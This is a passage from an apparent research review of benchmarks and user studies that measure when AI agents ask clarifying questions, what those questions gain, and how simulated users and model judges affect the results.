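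| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. Recovery on MCP-Atlas ranged from 43% for Gemini 3 Flash to 67% for Sonnet. The recovery ratio is less reliable on the other two benchmarks because they contain several incomplete versions of some tasks, so their complete and incomplete scores cover different mixes of tasks.

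Asking helped more when the request was missing more information. With one piece of information removed from an MCP-Atlas task, Opus had a pass rate of 60.5% without asking and gained 13.2 points from asking. With two pieces removed, its pass rate was 38.7% without asking and it gained 41.9 points, so its recovery rose from 33% to 68%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also had higher recovery with two pieces missing, perhaps because the need to ask is more obvious then.

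Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro and still passed 73% of the incomplete tasks. About two-thirds of the incomplete tasks are versions that an agent had completed at least once during labelling, and Gemini 3 Flash passed most of these versions.

The agent that asked no questions also provides a check on the other agents' results, because any change between its two conditions must come from chance or from the presence of the tool. Its pass rate barely moved, but the average share of checkpoints it passed rose 7 points, from 43.5% to 50.5%. The three agents that did ask gained between 4.9 and 8.1 points on that measure. An improvement of that size on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that questions helped.

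GPT-5.2's 22-point gain in pass rate is too large to dismiss this way, but it is probably an overestimate. All of it came from 31 outcome-critical versions, where GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 71%. The 0% may only reflect that those versions were selected using GPT-5.2's own failed trials. Researchers can avoid this problem by selecting tasks with one set of trials and measuring the score on the incomplete versions with another.

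### Putting a price on questions

To compare agents that ask different numbers of questions, Pu and colleagues report the gain per question, which is the points gained divided by the total number of questions in all trials. Sonnet gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question, compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.2. Sonnet's total amounts to 0.6 questions per trial, so the 0.8 in the table may be somewhat high.

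Gain per question favours agents that rarely ask, even if they gain little. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest value on any benchmark, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of trials and gained 4.8 points. Opus gained 7.1 points there, but its gain per question was only 0.08. An agent that asks one question in 300 trials and gains one point would score 1.0, far above every agent in the study, while recovering almost none of the loss.

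A net score avoids this by subtracting a price for each question:

net gain = points gained − price × questions per trial

The price says how many percentage points of success a user would give up to avoid one question. If a successful run saves the user an hour and answering a question takes three minutes, the price is 3/60, or 5 points. Applied to the MCP-Atlas results, this gives:

| Agent | Price 0 | Price 5 | Price 10 | Price 20 |
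|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.0 | 27.9 | 23.9 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.0 | 23.6 | 15.2 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 23.0 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0 | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.0 | 18.4 | 15.8 | 10.5 |

GPT-5.2 is joint first when questions carry no penalty and last when each one deducts 10 points. If the penalty is above about 19 points, its user would be better off if it never asked. The smaller differences in the table are less certain. For example, another breakdown by Pu and colleagues gives Gemini 3 Pro a gain of 31 points instead of 26, which would put it level with Opus. The pass rates are also based on each agent's best of three trials, so a user would have to answer the questions in all three to get that success rate.

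No single penalty for interruptions suits every user, and Pu and colleagues leave the burden of interruptions to future work. They tested whether an agent responds to a description of that burden by adding one of three notes to Sonnet's prompt on MCP-Atlas. In the supervisor version, the user is waiting in a live session to answer questions, and the agent must not guess. In the standard version, the user is doing other work but is available. In the busy-executive version, the agent may interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure, and should make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The gain here is the increase in the average share of checkpoints passed.

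| Instruction | Questions in 300 trials | Gain | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |
| Original prompt | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Standard | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 | 0.10 |

The average gain per question doesn't show how little the additional questions added. Moving from the executive prompt to the original one brought 62 more questions and 6.6 more points, about 0.11 points per extra question. Moving from the original prompt to the supervisor one brought 80 more questions but only 2.3 more points, or 0.03 per extra question. By net score, the supervisor prompt is best when the penalty per question is below about 9 points, the original prompt when it is between 9 and 32, and the executive prompt when it is higher. A developer who chose by average gain per question would have no reason to prefer the original prompt to the executive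 one, even though the original gained 6.6 points more.

### Where a good question stops helping

A question improves the result only if it targets the missing information, the user supplies that information, the agent uses it, and the agent is capable of the task. Suppose an agent always fails without a certain fact. It asks about the right thing in 80% of runs, gets a correct answer to 90% of those questions, uses 90% of the answers, and can do the task 70% of the time once it knows the fact. It will succeed in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 45%, of runs. With a complete request, it would succeed in 70%, so its recovery, the first rate divided by the second, is 65%. The division removes the effect of task difficulty, but recovery still combines the other three steps.

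Ambig-DS separates failures caused by choosing the wrong column from failures with other causes. Without asking, GPT-5.4 built its model for the wrong column in 63% of target runs. When it could ask, it still chose the wrong column in 24%, either because it asked nothing useful or because it did not follow the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery was only 73% when it could ask, even though it chose the intended column in 96% of runs, so few of its remaining losses can come from misunderstanding the target.

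An agent can also ask a relevant question that the user can't answer. In Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug would not know. The simulated user replied that it didn't have that information, so the agent wasted a turn.

Qwen 3 Coder asked which files needed changing, received the answer, and then searched the code for the same files anyway. Its success rate was lower in runs where it had been told the locations. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues' judge model found that agents had problems using the answer in 7% to 15% of trials with questions and misinterpreted it in 8% to 30%. GPT-5.2 had the highest rates of both.

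A correct answer to a clarifying question can't make up for an agent's lack of skill or effort. On the metric tasks in Ambig-DS, GPT-5.4 Nano submitted something with no real modelling behind it, such as a constant prediction, in 49% of runs without asking and 46% with asking. Asking did reduce its submissions built for the wrong metric from 13% to zero. But its 83% recovery on these tasks is little evidence that its work was good, since it scored only 0.11 even with the complete request.

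### Supplying the answer without waiting for a question

Researchers can find out what the information itself is worth by giving it to the agent partway through a run, whether or not the agent would have asked. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, did this with 84 LHAW tasks and four models, in more than 6,000 runs:

1. They run the complete task and record the average number of actions the agent needs.
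2. They give the agent the incomplete task and remove its tool for asking.
3. After 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, they insert a message from the user with the missing information, worded as something the user forgot to mention.
4. They compare the results with runs in which the agent had the information from the start or never received it.

If the complete task takes 20 actions on average, the message with the answer arrives at action 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18. Since the answer is always correct and always arrives, differences in how well the agents ask cannot affect the result. The table shows pass@3 for missing goals, such as what to produce, and missing inputs, such as which file to use.

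| Tasks | Missing | Complete | Never supplied | At 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas | Input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

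In Gulati and colleagues' MCP-Atlas results, an early answer about the goal recovered 95% of the loss, but an answer 30% of the way through a run recovered only a quarter. An answer about inputs recovered about half of the loss at 10% and only an eighth at 30%. The figures for inputs don't support their conclusion that this information keeps its value until about the middle of a run.

They also write in their summary that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never supplying it. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, because even at 90% an answer about the goal raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. It may be easier for an agent to revise code than to undo a series of tool calls. Part of the difference may also come from the method. Where the complete task took one action on average, all five messages arrived at the first action, including those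 counted as late.

These samples are small. The MCP-Atlas goal results come from 18 combinations of task and model, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is from 14 successes to nine. For missing constraints on MCP-Atlas, agents succeeded 12% of the time both with the complete request and without the information, so there was no lost performance for questions to recover. That score is strangely low for tasks that GPT-5.2 and two other models had each solved in LHAW, so the two studies may have scored success differently.

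An early answer can also save work without changing whether the task succeeds. On TheAgentCompany, the share of actions before the message that were missing from the complete run rose from zero when the message came at 10% to 21.7% when it came at 90%. Gulati and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit on the waste because some of the extra actions may have been useful exploration.

In a separate set of 300 TheAgentCompany runs, the agents could decide for themselves when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In LHAW, the rates for the same three models on tasks from the same benchmark were 87%, 79% and 32%, respectively. How often a model asks evidently depends heavily on the setup, which is a good reason to measure the value of information separately.

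Forced injection probably overstates what an agent could gain by asking, because the unprompted message gives the agent a fact and also signals that the fact matters. An agent that asks has to notice first that the fact is missing.

### Which kinds of information matter most

The same idea can be used to compare kinds of information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues made 700 incomplete fault reports by removing one to three kinds of information, such as error messages or steps to reproduce the fault. Without asking questions, their coding agent succeeded on 23.7% of the incomplete reports and 43.8% of the complete ones. They then used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information contributed.

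Shapley values divide a joint result among its contributors. Suppose an agent sending the quarterly report guesses the right team 50% of the time and the right version 80% of the time. It succeeds in 40% of runs if it knows neither, 80% if it knows only the team, 50% if it knows only the version, and 100% if it knows both. Learning the team adds 40 percentage points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 45 points. Learning the version adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, for an average of 15. The two values add up to the 60-point difference between knowing neither and knowing both.

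With *n* kinds of information, the calculation averages over every order in which they could arrive:

value of *i* = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [v(S and *i*) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of the other kinds and v(S) is the success rate when the agent has those kinds. The researchers couldn't test every combination on every report, so they trained a model to predict success from the kinds present and calculated the values from its predictions. The table gives the weights they derived for CLARITI's training and the share of 112 poorly specified real reports that lacked each kind.

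| Kind of information | Weight | Missing from real reports |
|---|---|---|
| What error occurs | 34.0% | 65% |
| How to implement the fix | 18.4% | 37% |
| Software version and environment | 16.3% | 3% |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 14.3% | 12% |
| What should happen instead | 10.5% | 33% |
| External references | 6.5% | 15% |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that people most often leave out less important information. They write that 65% of the reports lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked the error, but their table reverses these figures. If the table is right, people most often omit the most important information, and the argument fails.

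The ranking is tentative because, as the researchers acknowledge, the intervals around the values overlap. They also averaged the size of each contribution without regard to its sign, so a kind of information with a high value affected the predictions but may not have raised success every time. A kind that matters on average may also be useless for a particular report. Asking about the error message is a sensible first choice when an agent knows little else, but it doesn't help if only the version number is missing.

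### Estimating the result when nobody replies

Huang and colleagues used a simpler method in AM-Bench, with no simulated user or injected answers. They tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six unclear ones. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded only if it completed the task and respected the task's constraints.

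A question counts if the agent explicitly asks the user or the controlling program for information or permission relevant to the task. An agent that checks its own work or verifies the output of a tool has not asked a question. GPT-5.5 identified the questions in the records, and the researchers audited its labels. Nobody answered them. Instead, the researchers estimated what an answer would have achieved by replacing the result of every run that contained a question:

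estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the run contained a question and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. A run without a question keeps its result. If a run contained a question and failed, and the same agent succeeded in two of three runs on the complete version, the estimate for that run rises from 0 to 0.67.

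Agents succeeded in 76.5% of the complete runs. The last column shows how much of the loss the estimated gain would recover.

| What was unclear | Success | Estimated success | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% | 13% |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 38% |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% | 14% |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 29.1% | 17% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7% |
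| Constraint, missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4% |

The estimate assumes that every question was perfect and got a perfect answer. An agent that asks only whether it may overwrite a file is scored as if the user had given it the complete request. It gets the same credit if it asks at the end of the run, after breaking a rule. If only half of the questions about missing goals had gotten the needed information, and the other runs had ended as they did, the gain would have been about 12 points instead of 24.

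The estimates therefore lean high, but they aren't strictly an upper limit, because if an agent asked and succeeded, the formula replaces its success with an average that may be lower. No run succeeded when constraints were missing, so an estimated gain of 3.2 points there implies that only about 4% of runs contained a question, and better answers would hardly help when agents ask so rarely.

#### Differences between models and harnesses

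The harness NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs with unclear requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw. NullClaw's observed success rate, measured without replies to its questions, was 2.3 points below Codex's, but its estimated rate, which assumes perfect replies, was 6.4 points above. The way a benchmark handles questions can therefore determine whether a harness that stops to ask ranks above or below one that asks less often.

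Huang and colleagues report that how often agents asked varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 points) than between models (3.9 points). They point out that one harness, NullClaw, accounts for most of the variation between harnesses. Without it, that standard deviation would be about one point, though removing it could also change the spread between models. The result is good evidence that a harness can change how often a model asks, but weak evidence that harnesses generally matter more than models.

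The effect of switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw depended on the model. On unclear requests, it raised the success of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. The two GPT models led on complete requests but came fourth and fifth of the five on unclear ones. Stopping to ask does not seem to explain their drop in rank, because the order of the models stayed the same in the estimates.

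### What the success rate leaves out

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47 of the 100 incomplete tasks without asking and 78 with asking. Asking could have helped on anywhere from 31 to 53 tasks, because Opus may have failed up to 22 of the tasks with asking that it had solved without asking. It therefore solved between 25 and 47 tasks both ways, and any questions it asked on those were unnecessary for success. Publishing the results for each task would narrow these ranges, but because results vary by chance between runs, only repeated runs can show which tasks benefited from asking.

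GPT-5.2 asked many questions that could hardly have helped. It asked in 97% of its 300 MCP-Atlas trials, or all but about nine. Sixty trials were on benign versions, where agents reliably inferred what was missing, so GPT-5.2 must have asked in at least 50 of those. Its pass rate on these tasks was 95% without asking and 85% with it. That is a difference of two tasks out of 20, too small to show that the questions did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. The overall gain of 32 points obscures this because it also includes the successes on outcome-critical tasks.

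Lucky guesses also distort the comparison, because they raise the score an agent gets without asking. In the target tasks of Stoisser and colleagues, when the agents couldn't ask, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the intended column in 55% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 27%. Gemini therefore had less to gain from asking, and gained 0.11 compared with GPT-5.4's 0.20. If a user cares only about results, a question does help less when the agent would have guessed correctly. But if nothing in the data indicates which column the user means, both agents had equally good reason to ask.

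Running each task twice and swapping which column counts as correct would expose such guesses, much as the paired versions of the facts did in *Why Didn't It Check?*

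## Simulated users, model judges and the people who answer

In most experiments so far, a program rather than a person answered the agent's questions. If the program gives more helpful answers than a person would, the agent's questions look better than they are.

### How simulated users answer

HiL-Bench answers each question by looking up the stored resolution of the gap it targets. Every agent that asks about the same gap gets the same answer, so researchers can tell exactly which gaps each agent resolved. But the lookup doesn't reproduce the hesitation, memory lapses and misreadings of human users, so it can't show how an agent copes with a poor answer.

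A lookup can also return more than the agent asked for. In the runs where Gulati and colleagues let agents decide when to ask, the simulated user answered any question with the text that had been missing from the request, so "Any more details?" worked as well as a precise question. These runs can show whether and when an agent asks, but not whether it asks about the right thing. The prompt also included a warning that the task might lack critical information and an instruction to ask for it, so the low clarification rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in those runs are strong evidence of reluctance to ask.

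Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulate the user with a language model that is given what the user meant, along with some background. It must answer truthfully in one sentence from that information or reply "That is irrelevant". The agent can phrase its questions freely and follow up on the replies. However, under these instructions an agent could ask "What did you mean?", and the simulated user could truthfully reveal everything. Ask2Decide, the planning benchmark by Tang and colleagues, prevents this by requiring that questions to its simulated operator concern specific objects, and no more than three at a time.

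Other simulated users have a persona, meaning they answer in a particular manner, such as vaguely or evasively. In *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes and assesses clarifying questions for search, settings control how long the simulated user's answers are and how likely it is to reveal what it is searching for. Personas let researchers test agents on difficult users. But two agents may then score differently because the simulated user happened to answer them differently, and someone has to check that its answers kept to the facts.

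The effect of an over-helpful user is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent that learns nothing guesses the right report and team with probability *g*. A precise question always gets the answer, while a vague one gets it only if the user volunteers it, with probability *r*. The difference in success between the two questions is

(1 − *r*) × (1 − *g*)

With four equally likely combinations of report and team, *g* is 25%. If the user never volunteers anything, the precise question is worth 75 points more than the vague one. If the user volunteers the answer 90% of the time, the difference shrinks to 7.5 points, which a small benchmark would probably miss.

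### How people answered

To find out how people answer, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 22 planning tasks, which produced 321 replies over 79 sessions. The participants read notes about the day, answered questions from an agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and accepted or rejected its plans. They weren't experts in the work, so the app showed them whether each plan would succeed, and an optional helper pointed them to the note a question was about.

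The same agent also worked with two simulated operators. One was a language model given the notes and the rules for answering in a single prompt. The other, CalOp, was calibrated on the human sessions.

| | People | Uncalibrated | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply, without spaces and punctuation | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Average number of notes that a reply revealed | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
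| Replies to a wrong plan that omit the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plans that were optimal | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Average loss of the final plan (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

People often responded to a wrong plan by saying only that it was wrong or by giving a hint, whereas the uncalibrated operator nearly always explained what was wrong, so the agent got the missing fact without asking. Even a rejection without an explanation is useful, because the agent learns that something has changed. In the main experiment, with CalOp, GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after at most two revisions. Tang and colleagues therefore judge an agent's questions by its first plan, before any feedback.

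Overall, people disclosed slightly more notes per reply than the uncalibrated operator. The agent's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 48% of runs with that operator. After revisions, those rates fell to 7.6% and 6.1%, or about six of 79 sessions and four of 66 runs. The uncalibrated operator therefore made the agent look worse before feedback and, at most, slightly better afterwards.

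*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also compares simulated users with people. The conversations had similar numbers of turns and words per turn, but simulated users were polite in 39% of their turns and people in 20%. Simulated users asked questions in 19% of their turns, compared with 10% for people overall and only 4% for Nigerian participants. The agents asked questions in 52% of their turns with simulated users and 56% with people. A clarification rate measured with simulated users may therefore differ somewhat from one measured with people.

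### Calibrating a simulated operator

CalOp produces each reply in three steps:

1. A program decides how to behave, using rates observed in people. It chooses whether to accept a plan, reject it, hint at the problem or correct it, how long the reply should be, and how many facts it may contain.
2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's message asks about. If the agent names an object whose details have changed, the reply has to state the change with the exact numbers.
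3. A second call to the model writes the reply at the chosen length, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

The rates came from nine of the participants. To test the result, Tang and colleagues gave CalOp the conversation that had preceded each of the 321 human replies and let it write its own. They then compared averages on eleven measures, such as reply length and the number of notes disclosed:

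distance = (1/11) Σ |simulated average − human average| / human average

The denominator has a minimum of 0.05 so that rare behaviours don't dominate. The distance was 0.395 for the uncalibrated operator and 0.213 for CalOp.

This improvement is less impressive than it looks. By the averages in the table, more than half of it comes from reply length and how often replies omit the correcting fact. CalOp takes both from the human rates, so they should match almost by construction. CalOp was also the best of five versions, and the 321 replies included those from the nine participants whose behaviour it copied. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a test on unseen people.

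CalOp's answers were factually reliable. Only 1.1% were wrong or invented, and a scripted agent that asked about every note found the optimal plan on 21 of the 22 tasks. On the other task, CalOp mentioned a football match but didn't say that the person couldn't attend.

It is less clear whether calibration makes an agent's results more realistic. With CalOp, the average loss was closer to the human figure, but the share of optimal plans was further from the human share, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. In a separate test on 24 tasks, the first plan was unworkable on 16 with CalOp and on 14 with the uncalibrated operator. When the operator supplied every fact at the start, the number of unworkable first plans fell to one or two. The finding that missing information causes most failures therefore holds with either operator. It is unknown whether the choice of operator changes the ranking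 of agents, because only one agent worked with both.

*JumpStarter* (2024), which describes an assistant for planning projects, calibrates its simulated user on just 16 logged sessions, to make it less compliant. People had saved only 75% of the assistant's drafts, whereas an uncalibrated simulated user might accept them all.

### Users who are vague, wrong or unwilling

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, test how models respond to unhelpful answers. They start with 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarifying question, and continue each one with six kinds of user reply:

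- **Precise:** The user supplies the missing information.
- **Vague:** The user says something like "Sort of, I guess."
- **Off-topic:** The user talks about something else.
- **Contradictory:** The user says that a task is urgent and then that there's no rush.
- **Factually wrong:** The user says that Paris is the capital of Germany.
- **Refusal:** The user declines to answer or tells the model to get on with it.

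The model reads the dialogue and decides whether to ask again or answer. After a precise reply or a refusal, the correct decision is generally to answer, and after the other four types of reply it is to ask again. The replies are already written, so a model can't get a better one by asking a better question.

The table shows the percentage of correct decisions after the user's first reply, for six of the ten models tested. The last column, calculated from the others, is recall minus the false-alarm rate for the decision to ask again, in percentage points.

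| Model | Precise | Vague | Off-topic | Contradictory | Wrong | Refusal | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56 | 73 | 77 | 68 | 55 | 57 | 64 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 96 | 95 | 97 | 84 | 15 | 72 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 95 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 36 | 75 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97 | 37 | 60 | 42 | 39 | 73 | 58 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94 | 68 | 79 | 73 | 75 | 60 | 75 | 50 |
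| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 85 | 91 | 89 | 89 | 39 | 77 | 43 |

The scores depend heavily on how readily a model asks again. Four of the six kinds of reply call for another question, so a model that always asked again would average 67%, which is higher than o3's average. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled unhelpful replies well mainly because it asked again in most cases, including 85% of those where the user had refused to answer. The small Qwen model tended not to ask again. Llama had the best average of the ten models, but the larger Qwen model was better at distinguishing replies that call for another question from those that don't.

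At this point in the dialogue, eight of the ten models were more likely to ask again when they should have answered than to answer when they should have asked again. This conflicts with Luo and colleagues' conclusion that models consistently ask too little.

They also report that accuracy falls as a dialogue gets longer, but part of this fall seems to come from the scoring, which apparently counts a second decision as correct only if the first was too. Llama 3.1 8B was right in 53.4% of first turns and, in the results by type of user, 71.2% of second turns. The results by turn list its second-turn accuracy as 38.0%, which is the product of the two. The same calculation works to within a point for all ten models. On such a measure, a model that was right 80% of the time at every turn would score 64% on the second turn and 51% on the third. Even so, three models scored higher on the third turn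 than on the second, while the scores of the two Qwen models and the small Llama model fell sharply.

The paper's method, ClarifyAgent, guesses what kind of user it has before deciding what to do. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised average accuracy from 71.2% to 88.4%, and accuracy after refusals from 44.4% to 81.7%. In this benchmark, however, the kind of user determines the correct decision, so a model that identifies the kind has little left to work out. Outside the benchmark, a refusal doesn't always mean an agent should continue. If a user won't say which version of a report to send, the safe choice may be to send nothing.

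### What model judges rate

In HiL-Bench, a model judge matches each question to a list of known gaps, a narrow decision that people can check. The judge's decision also determines which answers the agent receives. If it wrongly rejected 10% of good questions, an agent that asked one perfect question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). These errors would lower the agent's pass rate as well as its precision.

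The other job is to rate how good a question is, without a list. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score questions from 0 to 5 for how well they would resolve the ambiguity. Its scores had a correlation of 0.658 with human scores, so one set accounts for about 43% of the variation in the other (0.658²). People and the judge agreed on the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on some of the weakest. This agreement is adequate for separating good models from bad ones, but not for deciding between two similar questions. GPT-4.1 also scored its own questions along with those of other models.

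#### A simulated crowd

Siro and colleagues replaced the single judge with three copies of GPT-4o, using different prompts and degrees of randomness to make them act as strict, typical and lenient judges. Each rated questions from 1 to 10 on seven aspects, including clarity, specificity and usefulness. The three agreed closely. For usefulness, the intraclass correlation was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. But copies of one model are likely to share its preferences, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

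A comparison with human raters shows how far a simulated crowd's consistency and accuracy can diverge. The raters and the crowd each compared answers written by people with answers written by a simulated user. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, measures agreement within the crowd.

| Aspect of the answer | Agreement within the crowd (kappa) | Agreement between crowd and people |
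|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.81 | 53% |
| Relevance | 0.68 | 73% |
| Usefulness | 0.62 | 68% |
| Overall quality | 0.71 | 75% |

Naturalness was the aspect on which the copies agreed most with each other and least with people. They rated the simulated user's answer more natural in 55% of pairs and the human's in 38%, while people were almost evenly divided. Judges like these would be a poor way to check whether a simulated user sounds human.

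Siro and colleagues asked 30 crowd workers to rank sets of five questions from different sources. The workers and the simulated crowd both ranked questions from one method of prompting GPT-4 first and questions written by people last. This agreement makes it less likely that the simulated crowd's ranking merely reflected a bias toward text by a related model. The order in the middle depended on the judge. The lenient copy ranked Llama's questions second, while the typical copy ranked them below those from a basic GPT-4 prompt.

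A high rating also didn't guarantee much better results. The simulated crowd rated the winning method's questions 3.8 points more useful than those from the basic prompt. When search systems used the questions together with simulated answers, the share of searches with a relevant top result rose from 35.0% to 37.7% with one system, 46.7% to 47.0% with another and 52.1% to 54.3% with a third, but fell from 61.8% to 56.9% with a fourth. The search systems may have made poor use of good answers, but a developer who relied on the ratings would have expected much larger gains. Deng and colleagues' clarifier likewise helped less when they trained it with a judge's ratings as the reward instead of information gain.

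#### One model in all three roles

*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ask the questions, play the user and judge the conversation. In 200 dialogues about supply chains, the judge rated the questions 4.48 out of 5 for relevance and found that the agent had worked out the user's full request in 87% of cases.

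The judge has the full request, which protects it against some errors. In one kind of failure, the simulated user asked for a forecast for "the upcoming summer month" and the agent accepted this, although the full request specified June 2025. The judge can catch this mistake by comparing the agent's final version with the full request. Ratings of whether a question is clear or relevant have no such protection. If Claude writes a question in its usual phrasing, another copy of Claude will probably interpret it easily and rate it highly, even if a warehouse manager would find it confusing.

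To validate the judge, one author scored 50 of the dialogues on a single measure, whether the agent had tried to clarify everything that was missing. The correlation with the judge's scores was 0.87, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.92. This is encouraging for that measure, but the judge could still be too generous, because the correlation would be 1 even if the judge had scored every dialogue exactly one point higher than the author did. Zhao and colleagues describe the check as preliminary and recommend several independent annotators. Giving the three roles to models from different developers would show how much the scores depend on using Claude for all of them.

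### How questions change what users check

Even an accurate simulated user can't show how answering questions affects a person. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 180 participants, who each completed three everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat or arranging a group dinner. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant gave them a plan, and the other half got a plan straight away.

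Every task had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. In one task, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the user could fit it personally or have someone else do it. The questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts. The plans followed the participants' answers, and preferences without an answer were set at random. In both groups, one of the three plans met every requirement and the other two each broke one. For example, a plan might match a participant's preference for fitting the lock personally but include a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

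| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the plan | 81 s | 55 s |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81 s | 60 s |
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The effects were small to moderate. The differences were 0.54 standard deviations for reading time, 0.42 for evaluation time and 0.38 for the share of all plans accepted. For satisfaction, the difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, calculated from the published averages and spreads. Trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly. The reading and evaluation times exclude time spent on the questions, so participants who answered them didn't necessarily spend less time on the whole task.

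Participants who answered questions left the faulty part of the plan unchanged 72% of the time when a question had covered that part, and 59% of the time when none had. The 59% is close to the 57% in the group without questions. Participants also pointed out the error less often when a question had covered that part (23% compared with 37%). Those questions were about the user's preference, which the plan had respected, and not about the error.

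Satisfaction can therefore rise without a better outcome. Participants in both groups received two flawed plans each, and they accepted an average of 1.04 with questions and 0.78 without. Some of the extra satisfaction was deserved, because the plans suited participants' preferences better, and requests for preference-based changes fell from 19% to 11% of plans. But a satisfaction score combines this benefit with the comfort of feeling understood, and errors that the user misses don't lower it.

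The study probably exaggerates the practical harm, because two-thirds of its plans were flawed. If only 5% were flawed and acceptance rates stayed the same, the questions would lead users to accept about 14 more sound plans per hundred and less than one more flawed plan. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how serious the errors are. Participants also faced no real consequences, and they might check a plan more carefully if it involved signing a lease.

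Zheng and colleagues offer several explanations. Answering a question and seeing the answer in the plan may make that part of the task feel settled. Alternatively, people may read less critically when a paragraph matches their own choice, in which case the content of the plan may matter more than the exchange. Participants had also thought about the topics in the questions beforehand, so they may have read faster. Familiarity would explain the shorter times, but by itself it doesn't explain why people felt less need to check or kept more errors in the parts they had discussed.

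The experiment can't separate the first two explanations, because every plan shown after questions also followed the answers. It would help to show some participants a plan that matched their preferences without asking them anything in that session, or to ask questions and then ignore the answers.

### What questions cost the people who answer

The participants in *Is That Clear?* didn't find the questions burdensome. They rated the extra effort 2.8 out of 7 on average, and only 17% rated it 5 or more. But they got only two questions per task, each with two ready-made options, and were already sitting in front of the assistant.

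*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) tested how many questions people would tolerate in a product search. The 53 participants, recruited through the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, took part in 1,025 conversations. They answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, and 70.3% of them answered between 4 and 12. In a questionnaire afterwards, half said they were willing to answer 6 to 10. That is far more than the one or two questions per task that many agents ask, but crowd workers have agreed to spend their time on the study, and answering questions was their task.

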